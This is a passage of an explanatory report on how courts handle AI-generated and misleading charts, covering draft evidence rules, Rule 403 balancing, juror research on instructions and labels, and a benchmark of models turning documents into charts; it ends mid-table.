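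The redraft's explanatory note lists questions for the judge that would also help anyone assessing an AI-made chart outside court. Is the training data representative of the people or things in this case? Has anyone validated the system in similar conditions? Does it keep records that would let someone reproduce or audit the output? Have independent evaluators tested it? Does the opposing party have enough information about how it works?

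If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party hasn't shown the result is reliable. The note allows an exception if an expert explains how developers trained the system and shows, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. Under the note, McCullough's complaint about opaque methods would have been a serious obstacle for Puloka but not an automatic bar.

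The redraft covers only evidence, so it leaves out illustrative aids, a large class of visuals. An illustrative aid is not evidence under Rule 107, so a lawyer could show jurors an AI-made chart as an aid without meeting Rule 707. The witness whose testimony the chart illustrates would have to support what it shows, and the judge could still exclude it as misleading, but nobody would have to prove that the model was reliable.

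### A proposal close to the shelf

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to publish the redraft. Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee that reviews its proposals, had suggested letting technical experts and practicing lawyers examine it first. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) described the decision as a dramatic delay.

The discussion moved to a meeting in Boston on October 15, which PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) lists as open to the public. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, the symposium there was to consider whether the AI rules were necessary at all, and then how to write them so they would keep working as the technology changed.

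By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, citing concern about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. It did not report a vote to abandon the rules. Even a rule published in the summer of 2026 could not have taken effect before December 2028, so federal judges will handle AI output under the existing rules for some years whatever the committee decides.

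### Treating the machine's answer as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes filling the gap with the much older hearsay rule by extending its definition of hearsay to statements by AI (Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). Hearsay is a statement that a person made outside the courtroom and that a party offers as evidence that it is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay, with many exceptions, so a police officer usually can't testify that a neighbor named the defendant as the culprit. But no rule squarely stops the officer from testifying that ChatGPT did so, because ChatGPT isn't a person.

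The proposal would not exclude all AI output. Bellin argues that the hearsay framework is well suited to separating AI evidence that courts should admit from AI evidence they should exclude. The committee had considered hearsay a poor fit. Courts usually address hearsay by bringing in the speaker for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin would presumably reply that the hearsay exceptions already deal with speakers who can't come to court, by having judges consider whether the circumstances make the statement trustworthy.

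An advantage of this approach is that a party couldn't simply hand the jury a model's bar chart headed "Breakdowns doubled", because the chart would count as a statement. The risk is that a company that has an AI system draw the same chart every Monday might argue that it falls under hearsay law's exception for routine business records. The other side could still object that the record was untrustworthy, which would raise the questions about testing and error rates again.

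### Ontario's draft rules

Ontario's proposals emphasize the prompt more. The Canadian province's Civil Rules Committee, which Lauwers chairs, has drafted two rules for civil cases and sent them to the attorney general. Wilbur reported in early November 2026 that Lauwers expected revised text that month.

The first rule applies when a party acknowledges that an AI system produced all or part of a piece of evidence. A judge may require the party to identify the system, its training data, its inputs and its prompts, and to provide evidence that the output is valid and reliable. The committee is particularly concerned about unrepresentative samples and the kind of discrimination that Ontario's human rights law forbids.

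Because lawyers may object that their prompts reveal litigation strategy and are privileged, the rule gives the other side no automatic right to see them. But Lauwers said of disclosing prompts, "if you don't, we may not admit the evidence", because a prompt can distort the output enough to make it unreliable. This rule addresses a chart's hidden assumption more directly than the text of Rule 707 does. The supplier would have a good chance of learning whether the grocery chain had asked for a count of breakdowns or for evidence that the freezers were failing.

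Ontario's second rule covers AI material that a party has not disclosed, including deepfakes. If a judge finds that an item is undisclosed AI content, it is presumed inadmissible. Depending on the final wording, this presumption could apply to an accurate chart whose maker merely failed to mention the software.

The US committee's counterpart, draft Rule 901(c), covers only whether an item is genuine. A party that calls an item an AI fabrication would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The side offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than courts usually apply to authenticity. Opponents of the draft argue that the problem is still rare. According to the minutes in Furman's report, 931 federal trial judges answered a survey, a response rate of 45%, and only 15 had encountered a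 deepfake challenge. Supporters worry that fakes are hard to detect, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta have raised the same concern. The committee has held this draft back too. Even if adopted, it wouldn't affect the freezer chart, because an AI model did draw that chart from the chain's own records, as the chain claims.

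## Weighing a visual's usefulness against its harm

A chart with correct numbers and a sound method can still do more harm than good in front of a jury. Under Rule 403, judges weigh a visual's value as proof against its dangers. A summary chart that meets Rule 1006 or a simulation that meets Rule 702 still has to pass this test.

### What goes on each side

Evidence needs very little value as proof to be relevant, but the amount matters under Rule 403, and it changes during a trial. In *Coleman v. Home Depot, Inc.*, an appeal in a job discrimination case, Becker (2002) wrote that a judge should assess that value when a party offers the evidence. A chart of monthly breakdowns proves a lot if jurors haven't heard the figures, but very little after three witnesses have read them out.

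On the other side are the six grounds in the House Judiciary Committee's text of the rule. The examples here are invented:

| Ground | What goes wrong | Example | Also in Rule 107? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair prejudice | Jurors decide on an improper basis | An animation lingers on a dying victim's face | Yes |
| Confusing the issues | Jurors turn to a side question | A chart in the freezer case shows how often other customers sued the supplier | Yes |
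| Misleading the jury | Jurors reach a false conclusion | A truncated axis makes a small rise look like a doubling | Yes |
| Undue delay | The visual holds up the trial | A simulation needs two days of testimony about its software | Yes |
| Wasting time | The visual addresses a point that hardly matters | An animated tour of a building whose layout nobody disputes | Yes |
| Needless repetition | Jurors already have the same proof | A fifth chart of the same totals | No |

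Surprise is not on the list. According to the drafters' notes printed with the United States Code's *Rule 403* (2013), a judge should give the surprised side more time instead of excluding the evidence. Maine's rule on illustrative aids does list surprise, as *Hinton v. Outboard Marine Corporation* (2012), a federal ruling in Maine, points out. Rule 107's drafters borrowed from Maine's rule but left surprise out. So a lawyer who first sees a slanted aid when the jury does has to argue that it is misleading or ask for time to study it.

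Under this test, a judge can exclude a chart only if its dangers "substantially" outweigh its value, so a chart whose dangers are slightly greater than its value is admitted. Becker describes a strong presumption in favor of relevant evidence and cites a Seventh Circuit ruling that a judge in doubt must admit it. The rule gives no figure for how much greater the dangers must be. Tanford (1989), in *A Political-choice Approach to Limiting Prejudicial Evidence*, counted 25 states that had copied the federal wording. Alaska had deleted "substantially", which makes exclusion easier there.

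### Rule 107 weighs something different

An illustrative aid proves nothing by itself, so Rule 107 has the judge weigh its "utility in assisting comprehension" rather than its value as proof. An aid is meant to repeat what a witness has just told the jury and can be useful in doing so, which is presumably why the rule drops needless repetition from the list of harms.

The committee's note to *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* warns that a party may prepare an aid to distort or oversimplify the evidence. Under Rule 107, a distortion should count against an aid twice, because a chart that exaggerates a witness's figures creates a danger and also makes the testimony harder to understand. A distorted summary chart with correct numbers still has value as proof of those numbers. An aid should therefore be easier to exclude than a summary chart with the same distortion, although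 the two tests are worded almost identically.

As Glover and colleagues explain, the new test also covers both aids that illustrate evidence and aids that illustrate a lawyer's argument, while courts often used to apply different standards to the two.

### Unfair prejudice and Old Chief

Most evidence hurts someone's case, so harm is a reason to exclude it only if the harm is unfair. *§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"*, a section of an evidence treatise, notes that if harm alone were enough, judges would have to exclude the most convincing proof, such as a confession.

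The Supreme Court explained what that means in *Old Chief v. United States* (1997). After a fight involving at least one gunshot, federal prosecutors charged Johnny Lynn Old Chief with several crimes, including possessing a gun as a convicted felon. His earlier conviction was for an assault that caused serious injury. He offered to concede that he was a felon if the jury didn't hear what his earlier crime was. The prosecutors refused, the trial judge let them introduce the record of the conviction, and the jury found him guilty.

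The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the trial judge had abused his discretion. The Court defined unfair prejudice, in a passage quoted by the UNC School of Government, as the capacity of relevant evidence "to lure the factfinder" into a guilty verdict on some ground other than proof of the crime charged. Jurors might reason that a man who had assaulted someone before had probably done it again. Even if they were unsure about the gun, they might convict him because he seemed to deserve prison.

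The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, also settled how to measure the value of evidence. The Court preferred comparing each item with any substitutes that are actually available to weighing it in isolation. If a substitute proves at least as much with less danger, the judge discounts the value of the first item, and then excludes it if the danger substantially outweighs the remaining value. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a party could choose the most inflammatory of several equally good proofs and risk only having to fall back on a milder one. Old Chief's admission proved everything that the prosecutors legitimately needed from the record.

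Justice Souter's opinion limited the holding to proof that someone is a felon. He also defended the prosecution's general right to prove its case with vivid evidence instead of the defendant's concessions, because jurors need to follow events and see why they matter. "A syllogism is not a story," he wrote. In dissent, Justice O'Connor thought a limiting instruction would have dealt with any harm, and that jurors would wonder why nobody had named the earlier crime. Professor Robinson later argued that the decision left unclear what unfair prejudice means and how much discretion judges have.

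A lawyer therefore can't use *Old Chief* to make an opponent replace every striking picture with a table. But its reasoning applies well to a chart with a truncated axis, because redrawing the axis doesn't interrupt the story a party is telling, and the new chart proves the same numbers without the exaggeration.

### Prejudicial or misleading

Suppose the animation in the *Serge* murder trial had shown blood and the dying woman's expression, with every detail matching the evidence. It would show jurors nothing false, but it could cause unfair prejudice by horrifying them too much to consider Serge's claim that she had attacked him with a knife. A gray bar chart of freezer breakdowns with a truncated axis wouldn't upset jurors, and they would be considering the right question, how much breakdowns rose. But the chart is misleading, so they might still get the answer wrong.

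Bandes and Salerno (2015) argue in *Emotion, Proof and Prejudice* that emotional responses to evidence are not necessarily prejudicial, and courts have often acted as if they agree. According to Tanford, judges generally admit accurate photographs of murder victims, however horrible, because the horror comes from the crime. They are more likely to object to a photograph of the victim in her coffin, which may be less shocking but has little to do with how she died.

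Evidence can also be unfairly prejudicial without stirring much emotion. Tanford cites research suggesting that jurors return larger verdicts when they learn that a defendant has insurance or plenty of money. Uniloc's pie chart may have harmed Microsoft both by misleading jurors and by showing them that the company could easily afford to pay.

Judges need to know whether a visual is inflammatory or misleading because the plainer substitute will be different. For a gruesome image, it might be the same picture with less color. *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone*, published in CONCEPT, describes a mock trial with 193 online participants in which gruesome photographs increased convictions in color but not in black and white. All the participants had already read a description of the injuries. Unless the color proves something, such as the extent of a burn,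 the black-and-white print is the kind of substitute that *Old Chief* has judges consider. Removing the color from a slanted chart would not make it less misleading.

### One chart, weighed step by step

Suppose the grocery chain's contract requires the freezer supplier to pay damages if yearly breakdowns rise "substantially" over three years. The repair records show 1,000 breakdowns in the first year, 1,020 in the second and 1,050 in the third. The chain offers a summary chart with correct counts and a clearly labeled axis that starts at 950. The first bar is 50 units tall and the third is 100, so breakdowns appear to double. They actually rose 5%, which gives the chart a lie factor of 20.

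The chart has considerable value as proof because jurors can't count 40,000 repair records themselves, and the change over three years is what the parties dispute. Starting the axis at 950 adds nothing to that value, which comes entirely from the three counts.

On the other side, there is a serious danger of misleading the jury, because the contract depends on the size of the rise, which the axis distorts. Jurors will probably have the chart in the jury room, with no witness to remind them about the scale. The supplier may also spend an hour of the trial on the axis. There is hardly any unfair prejudice, since the bars give jurors no reason to punish the supplier for something else.

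If this were the only possible summary, many judges would probably admit it. The numbers are right, the supplier can cross-examine, and the rule favors admission. Lawyers certainly know the trick, which Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *Excluding Prejudicial Demonstrative Exhibits at Trial* lists as the "Slippery Scale", but published rulings on it are hard to find. The result changes when the judge has other options or the contract is different:

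| Situation | Effect on the balance | Likely ruling |
|---|---|---|
| The chart starting at 950 is the only summary | The counts are valuable, but a 5% rise looks like a doubling | Close, leaning towards admission |
| The chain can easily redraw the bars from zero | The original adds nothing as proof that the new chart lacks | Exclude the original and admit the new chart |
| A table of the three counts appears beside the original | Jurors can work out the 5%, but the bars still look dramatic | Probably admit both |
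| The contract sets a limit of 1,030 breakdowns a year, drawn as a line across the chart | Jurors need to see which bars cross the line, which is hard on an axis from zero | Admit the original |

The table of counts may help less than hoped, because reading the values did not remove the exaggeration in the small experiment by Correll and colleagues. This gives the judge a reason to prefer the redrawn bars.

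The redrawn bars aren't perfectly neutral either, since they help the supplier by making the three years look the same. But they show the true proportions, and jurors can then argue about whether 5% is substantial.

The same reasoning applies to wording. If the chain had titled the chart "Breakdowns soar", the title would have added argument but no proof. According to the Federal Bar Association (2010), a federal judge in *United States v. Babajian* ruled that a party had to remove the words "true" and "inflated" from a "Sales Price" heading before offering the summary.

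Weighing a visual's usefulness against its harm is easiest when nobody can explain its numbers, because the visual then has almost no value. In *Gibbens v. Champion Industries, Inc.* (Eastern District of Louisiana, 2012), the plaintiff had not explained how he reached the amounts in several summaries. The judge found that the summaries failed Rule 1006 and would have failed Rule 403 even if they had met Rule 1006.

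### What happens on appeal

Appeal courts reverse a trial judge's balancing only for abuse of discretion, which Becker equates with a "clear error of judgment," not just a decision another judge might have made differently. In *Old Chief*, the Supreme Court said that appeal judges should review the ruling from the trial judge's position at the time. It also warned that a party does not win merely by showing that there was another way to prove the point.

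*Coleman* shows how forgiving appellate review of this weighing can be. Mary Coleman sued Home Depot for refusing her a sales job and then dismissing her as a cashier. The federal agency that handles discrimination complaints had written a letter finding reasonable cause to believe her. The trial judge excluded the letter because she thought it would cause unfair prejudice and confusion, and the jury found for Home Depot. The Third Circuit disagreed with the judge's general approach of testing the letter against Coleman's trial evidence without the agency's full record. It upheld the exclusion anyway, because Home Depot would have needed a lot of time to answer the letter's accusations about how it treated other employees.

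When an appeals court reviews a trial judge's decision to exclude evidence, the presumption in favor of admitting it conflicts with deference to the judge. Tabbert, in *Maximizing the Min-Max Test*, reports that most federal appeals courts use some version of a test that assumes the evidence has the highest value and the lowest danger it reasonably could. The courts apply the test inconsistently, so Tabbert wants it written into the rules.

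Reversals over pictures have been particularly rare. Tanford cites a Texas court that said in 1983 it knew of no reversal in the previous eleven years over photographs of a crime scene or a victim's body, and an Indiana manual that listed no decision in 25 years disapproving of such photographs. A 2004 opinion from Texas's highest criminal court, reproduced by Hall Approved, quotes judges acknowledging that they would often affirm an evidence ruling "either way". So the South Carolina Supreme Court could uphold the exclusion of Cantrell's crash animation without deciding that every careful judge would have excluded it.

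### Guesswork and discretion

Critics think that Rule 403 leaves too much to the individual judge. Tanford objects that judges have to weigh the usefulness of evidence against its harm, when both are uncertain and share no common unit. He found courts using "prejudice" in five different senses, and pairs of cases in which one judge admitted much the same kind of evidence that another had excluded. Temple Law School's *"Gruesome" Evidence, Science, and Rule 403* argues that courts have no workable measure of unfair prejudice. It contrasts a mass shooting trial, in which prosecutors called 226 witnesses although only the defendant's sanity was in dispute, with civil cases in which a court may keep an injured plaintiff out of the room in case jurors pity them. However, one extreme trial doesn't show how judges usually rule.

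Some evidence suggests that the guesses are unreliable. In *Evaluating the Prejudicial Effect of Evidence*, Teitelbaum, Sutton-Barbere and Johnson (1983) asked members of the public, lawyers and judges to read a trial summary and rate how prejudicial 40 pieces of evidence would be. The raters disagreed so much, both within and between groups, that the researchers doubted judges could routinely predict a jury's reaction. According to Tanford, who describes lawyers standing in for judges, they agreed least about a civil defendant's wealth and a criminal defendant's record of related offenses, which were the concerns raised by Uniloc's pie chart and Old Chief's conviction. The study is more than forty years old, and it is easier to be careless when rating evidence from a summary than when ruling in a real trial. There seems to be little newer research on how judges apply the rule.

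Defenders of discretion reply that the alternatives are worse. The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore used more than 400 sections of his treatise to try to specify when judges should exclude prejudicial evidence. In the 1940s, Edmund Morgan instead proposed leaving the matter entirely to trial judges, with no ruling serving as a precedent. A model code adopted his idea, but no state enacted the code. A later defender, Professor Kuhns, argued that situations vary too much for any meaningful rule. Tanford doesn't want detailed rules either, but he would have appeal courts set the principles that trial judges apply.

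The freezer chart supports Kuhns up to a point. A rule that every axis must start at zero would ban the chart in the one contract where jurors need it, while a rule that accepted any labeled axis would admit it where it misleads. But Open Casebook warns that a judge's discretion can reflect unconscious biases as well as the facts of a case.

Comparing substitutes, as *Old Chief* recommends, reduces the guesswork. A judge who has only the chart starting at 950 must estimate how strongly it will affect jurors. If a redrawn version is available, the judge only has to see that both charts prove the same counts and that one exaggerates the rise.

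## Correcting, explaining or excluding a misleading visual

A judge who thinks a chart will mislead the jury can do several things short of banning it. From mildest to strongest:

| Remedy | What speaks for it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-examination | The opponent, who has the best reason to find the fault, explains it to jurors | The picture stays up, and someone must be able to answer for it |
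| A competing exhibit | It answers a picture with a picture | The other side needs the data, the time and the money |
| A limiting instruction | It takes a minute and comes from someone who isn't on either side | Jurors have to understand it and follow it |
| An ordered change | It removes the fault and keeps the numbers | Some faults can't be separated from the picture |
| Keeping the visual out of the jury room | Jurors see it only while a witness or lawyer is explaining it | They may already have formed an impression |
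| Exclusion | Jurors never form the impression | They also lose whatever was true and useful |

If an aid fails Rule 107's balancing test, the judge should "prohibit the use of—or order the modification of—the illustrative aid", according to the drafters' note in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*. The note also mentions a limiting instruction for aids that the judge allows. Rule 403 provides only for excluding evidence, but a judge who would exclude a summary chart can also say what change would get it admitted.

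A court-ordered change works best when the fault is in one part of the visual, such as the axis or the title. Uniloc's pie chart could not be fixed this way because removing its misleading comparison with Microsoft's total revenue would have removed the whole chart.

The choice of remedy also depends on timing, because once jurors have seen a chart, excluding it means instructing them to disregard it.

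Courts tend to prefer correcting or explaining a misleading visual to excluding it. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court described cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instruction as the traditional ways to attack evidence that is shaky but admissible. All three leave the picture in front of the jurors and add something to it, usually an explanation. Most proposals for labeling AI-made content also rely on adding an explanation, so their usefulness depends largely on whether an explanation corrects the impression a misleading picture gives.

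### Explaining the fault on cross-examination

Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarizes a 2019 test of cross-examination, the mildest remedy. Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Margaret Bull Kovera showed 192 mock jurors a trial in which an expert relied on an intelligence test. In some versions the test was not very reliable, and in others the psychologist giving it already expected a particular result. Some jurors also saw a well-informed cross-examination, in which the expert had to say how reliable the test was and whether her expectations might have made it invalid. The cross-examination did not help jurors tell weak testing from sound testing.

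Cross-examination had more success with a simpler fault in two earlier experiments, where it taught jurors to notice that a study had no control group. A truncated axis is probably closer to that kind of fault, because a lawyer can point to the number at the bottom of the axis. But a juror can understand the axis and still see a big difference between the bars, as participants did in the experiment by Correll and colleagues.

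### Telling jurors to ignore something

A party can insist on a limiting instruction under Rule 105. Judges also give instructions to disregard, which tell jurors to ignore an item completely. Courts presume that jurors follow both kinds of instruction. *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* (2025), a lesson for trial lawyers, calls Rule 105 the most powerful evidence rule because this presumption can justify admitting almost anything.

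Judges have long doubted the presumption. In 1949, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that all practicing lawyers knew it to be "unmitigated fiction". In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court refused to rely on it when jurors in a joint trial had heard one defendant's confession accusing the other.

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence still had a small but consistent effect on verdicts after a judge told jurors to ignore it. The effect was smaller when the judge gave a reason that made sense to jurors, such as that the evidence was unreliable, and larger when the judge gave no reason or said only that the evidence was obtained illegally.

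Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, argues that this shows instructions work imperfectly, though critics often cite it as proof that they are useless. He listed 33 published experiments, and their results varied widely. In a study from the 1950s, mock jurors awarded more money after a judge told them to disregard a driver's insurance. In a 1973 London study, an instruction eliminated the effect of a defendant's earlier conviction.

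Sklansky also criticized the design of several experiments, which compared jurors who heard the evidence and the instruction with jurors who never heard the evidence. That comparison can show whether an instruction works perfectly, but testing whether it works at all requires a group that heard the evidence without the instruction. In most of the experiments, jurors also decided alone, although the few tests that allowed deliberation suggest that it helps jurors follow instructions.

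A recent pair of studies, *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024), included the missing group. In them, 624 people read about a man charged with murder after a bar fight. Three of the four groups also learned about an old, inadmissible conviction. A standard instruction to disregard it made no significant difference. However, people who learned about the conviction without an objection were no more likely to convict than people who never learned about it, so there was no effect for the instruction to undo.

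The fourth group received the standard instruction plus four additions that had looked promising together in a first study of 322 people. The defense lawyer questioned why the prosecution had raised the conviction, the judge explained why old convictions matter less, and jurors promised in advance to ignore inadmissible evidence and wrote advice for future jurors. The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.47 times as high with the standard instruction alone as with the full package. That result barely reached significance on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction (p = 0.049), and a test across all four groups found no difference. The package may help, but this evidence is weak.

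Jurors may not take in the instruction. In an experiment reported in *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, a judge's warning about misinformation had no effect on mock jurors' memory errors or decisions. When the researchers asked participants to summarize the judge's instructions, only 6.5% mentioned the warning. When asked directly about the warning, 25% said they didn't remember receiving it.

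Most of this research concerns convictions, confessions and wiretaps, so applying it to visuals takes some guesswork. Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009), in *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence*, found that mock jurors could ignore inadmissible evidence if it was neutral, but not if it was unusual. Jurors may therefore find it harder to set aside a vivid animation, which is probably more like the unusual evidence, than a bar chart, which might not be.

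Because giving a reason helps, a judge's instruction might also work better if it explained how the chart misleads. "This chart is only an illustration" is correct for an illustrative aid, but it gives jurors no reason to doubt the height of the bars. In the freezer case, a judge could say that the axis starts at 950 and that the bars make a 5% rise look like a doubling. None of these experiments tested an instruction like that.

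### Warnings and corrected charts

In *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*, Yang, Vargas Restrepo and colleagues (2021) found that truncated axes still made differences look larger to people they had taught about the problem. Across their five studies, 83.5% of participants showed the effect. So a general lesson about charts does not remove the exaggeration.

A correction attached to the particular chart does more. In January 2022, researchers asked 441 Americans to rate the difference between two bars on a scale from 0 (very small) to 100 (very big). The charts used real health data, and the bars always differed by 10 to 20%. Truncating the axis raised the ratings by about 32 points compared with accurate charts of the same data. Participants then saw one of four corrections:

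- an accurate version of the chart;
- a visual cue to help them read it properly;
- a written cue with the same aim;
- a written warning about biased communication and possible deceit.

On average, the corrections lowered the ratings by 12 points, or a bit more than a third of the exaggeration. The accurate version of the chart worked best, which supports correcting a misleading chart with another chart. The other three corrections worked about equally well. A week later, 400 of the participants rated the original misleading charts again. Their ratings were still 6 points below their starting level, but the accurate version no longer had an advantage over the other corrections.

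Exaggeration also fell slightly on new truncated charts that nobody had corrected, from 32 points to 28, and it was still 28 a week later. But participants began to rate the differences in accurate charts as smaller too. The researchers took this as a sign of general caution. They had no group that saw the charts without any correction, so some of the decline may have come from rating one chart after another.

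The fading matters less at trial than online, because lawyers can show the accurate chart again in closing argument. If the judge orders the change before trial, jurors never see the distorted version, so there is no first impression to correct.

### Labels about origin and labels about harm

Some labels, such as "made with AI", describe how a visual was made, while others, such as "false", identify what is wrong with it.

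Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested labels in experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. In the October 2023 experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. If belief follows a bell curve, that would move an average viewer to roughly the 44th percentile. A "false" label lowered belief by 0.23 standard deviations and a "manipulated" label by 0.27, though the difference between "false" and "AI-generated" could have been due to chance.

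The labels differed more clearly in how they affected people's willingness to share the post. "AI-generated" hardly changed it, but "false" and "manipulated" both reduced it. In a second experiment that December, labeling the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Even that label did not explain what was misleading about the image.

Every image in those experiments was misleading, so the experiments can't show how labels affect accurate ones. Other research suggests that labels can also have unwanted effects. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images, as intended, but more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. The labels also made people more skeptical of true claims illustrated with AI images. *People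 are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports a similar problem with news, as US and British participants distrusted labeled headlines even when they were true or written by a person.

The extra trust in unlabeled items is called the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which it persisted after participants learned how the labeling worked. Readers may therefore treat a human-made chart with a slanted axis as safe because it has no AI label. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) adds that people are confused about what AI labels mean, and that labeled posts may get less engagement, which gives people a reason not to disclose AI use.

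#### Believing the label and staying persuaded

A label can also inform people without changing their minds. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a short message by GPT-4o supporting a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest read nothing about the author.

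The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people told that an AI had written the message, 94.6% believed the label, but their support rose about as much as that of people who saw no label. The estimated difference was 0.11 points, with a margin of less than two points either way. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Calling the AI an "expert" may have offset some distrust, and the researchers picked topics on which few people have firm views.

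These results seem to conflict with those of Wittenberg and colleagues, which may be because the labeled material was different. People believe a photograph because they assume a camera recorded something, so learning that a model made it removes much of their reason to believe it. An argument can be just as good whoever wrote it. A chart of real figures is probably more like an argument, because its numbers stay correct when a model draws the bars. If so, an AI label would do little to correct a misleading chart. But none of these experiments put an AI label on a chart, so this is a guess.

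#### When people know that the video is fake

Even a label that tells people to reject the whole visual doesn't cancel its influence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a deepfake in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit taking a bribe. Participants then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). These are the average ratings from the second of their three experiments, which had 275 participants:

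| What participants saw | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| A version in which background noise hid the confession | −0.29 |
| The deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| The deepfake, after a warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| The deepfake, after a warning that this video was one | 0.62 |
| The real video, no warning | 2.18 |
| The real video, after a warning that deepfakes exist | 1.49 |
| The real video, after a false warning that it was a deepfake | 1.29 |

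The specific warning removed a little over 60% of the deepfake's effect. Some influence remained even among participants who said they believed the warning. The general reminder that deepfakes exist made people doubt the real confession too.

One weakness is that Carter was fictional. Participants may have taken the video as a hint about how the story was meant to go, which they wouldn't do with a real official. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

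A follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found that undermining the witness in the video, as a cross-examiner might, did not make the warning more effective. In one of its two experiments, the warning reduced guilt ratings more when the researchers presented the witness as highly credible.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Showing people an accurate version of the chart has the best direct support, although it comes mainly from one experiment that used simple two-bar charts and had no uncorrected group. The case for a court ordering the chart changed rests more on logic than on experiments, because jurors who see only the accurate chart don't have to recover from a distorted one.

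Explanations help, but they usually leave part of the false impression in place, as happened with instructions to disregard, lessons about truncated axes and warnings about deepfakes. A specific explanation that gives a reason is better supported by evidence than a general caution, which can also make people doubt accurate material. A limiting instruction is therefore a reasonable addition to a corrected chart, but a poor substitute for one. Labels that only disclose the use of AI have some effect on belief in misleading images, but there is no good evidence yet that they help people read misleading charts.

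The case for keeping a visual out of the jury room rests mostly on assumption. Rule 107's drafters had a plausible concern about how jurors would use an aid on their own, but none of these experiments tested it.

Excluding a visual prevents it from misleading the jury, but the judge must first notice what is wrong with it. Chorn and Kovera also gave 111 judges a summary of the expert evidence on intelligence testing, and the quality of the testing did not affect whether the judges would admit the evidence. A truncated axis is easier to spot than a flawed psychological test, so judges may do better with charts.

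## How charts made by AI go wrong, and how well errors are caught

Somebody has to notice a fault in a chart before any remedy can work. Knowing how a model made a chart helps in finding its faults, because each method tends to produce different ones. The checker may also be a model, since many people now ask AI systems to read charts for them.

### How a model makes a chart

An AI model can make a chart by writing plotting code. Given a table of freezer breakdowns, for example, it writes a short program that uses a plotting library such as Matplotlib (free software for Python) to draw the chart. The bars match the numbers in the program, so most faults come from those numbers or the chart's settings.

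A plotting library's default settings can exaggerate a change without anyone deciding to. Suppose the model plots the 1,000, 1,020 and 1,050 breakdowns as a line and sets no axis range. Matplotlib fits the axis to the data by default, so it runs from about 997 to 1,053, and a 5% rise takes up almost the full height of the chart. If the model plots bars instead, the axis starts at zero by default.

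An image generator produces the whole picture, including the lettering, from a written description, with no separate step for plotting the data. Unless the system adds a check, nothing ensures that a bar's height matches the number printed above it.

A model can also turn a long document into an infographic. It has to find the relevant figures, often calculate something from them, and draw the result. It may copy the wrong year, miscalculate a growth rate or fill a gap with an invented value. It also has to choose which figures to compare, and a report covering five companies over twelve years allows many comparisons.

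Whichever method the model uses, the person writing the prompt can ask for a slant. A court would sort the resulting faults roughly like this:

| Fault | Common origin | What a court would call it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or miscopied value | Summarizing a document, or a prompt with no data | Inaccuracy |
| Bars that don't match their labels | Drawing the picture directly | Inaccuracy, even if every label is right |
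| Numbers nobody can trace | No record of the prompt, data or code | Weak foundation |
| Axis that exaggerates a change | A default setting, or a request to slant | Misleading presentation |
| Missing comparison that would change the answer | Summarizing, or a one-sided prompt | Misleading presentation |

Weak foundation is often the easiest of these for an objector to show, as it was for Ira Citron, because prosecutors never explained their opening cash figure.

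### Wrong numbers in a convincing chart

*DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested each stage of turning a document into a chart, using 1,482 tasks built from scientific papers, company annual reports and reports on start-up markets. A model had to extract values from the document, calculate the values to plot, and write code for the chart. Another model then judged the finished chart by answering yes-or-no questions about its design and how it displayed the data.

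The start-up reports, which averaged 218 pages and reached the models as page images, produced the widest gap between appearance and numbers. In the last two columns, 1 would mean that the model's values matched the experts' list, with none missing and none extra:

| Model | Produced a working chart | Passed the visual checks | Extracted values | Calculated values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70% | 16% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
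| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 70% | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 74% | 0.20 | 0.45 |

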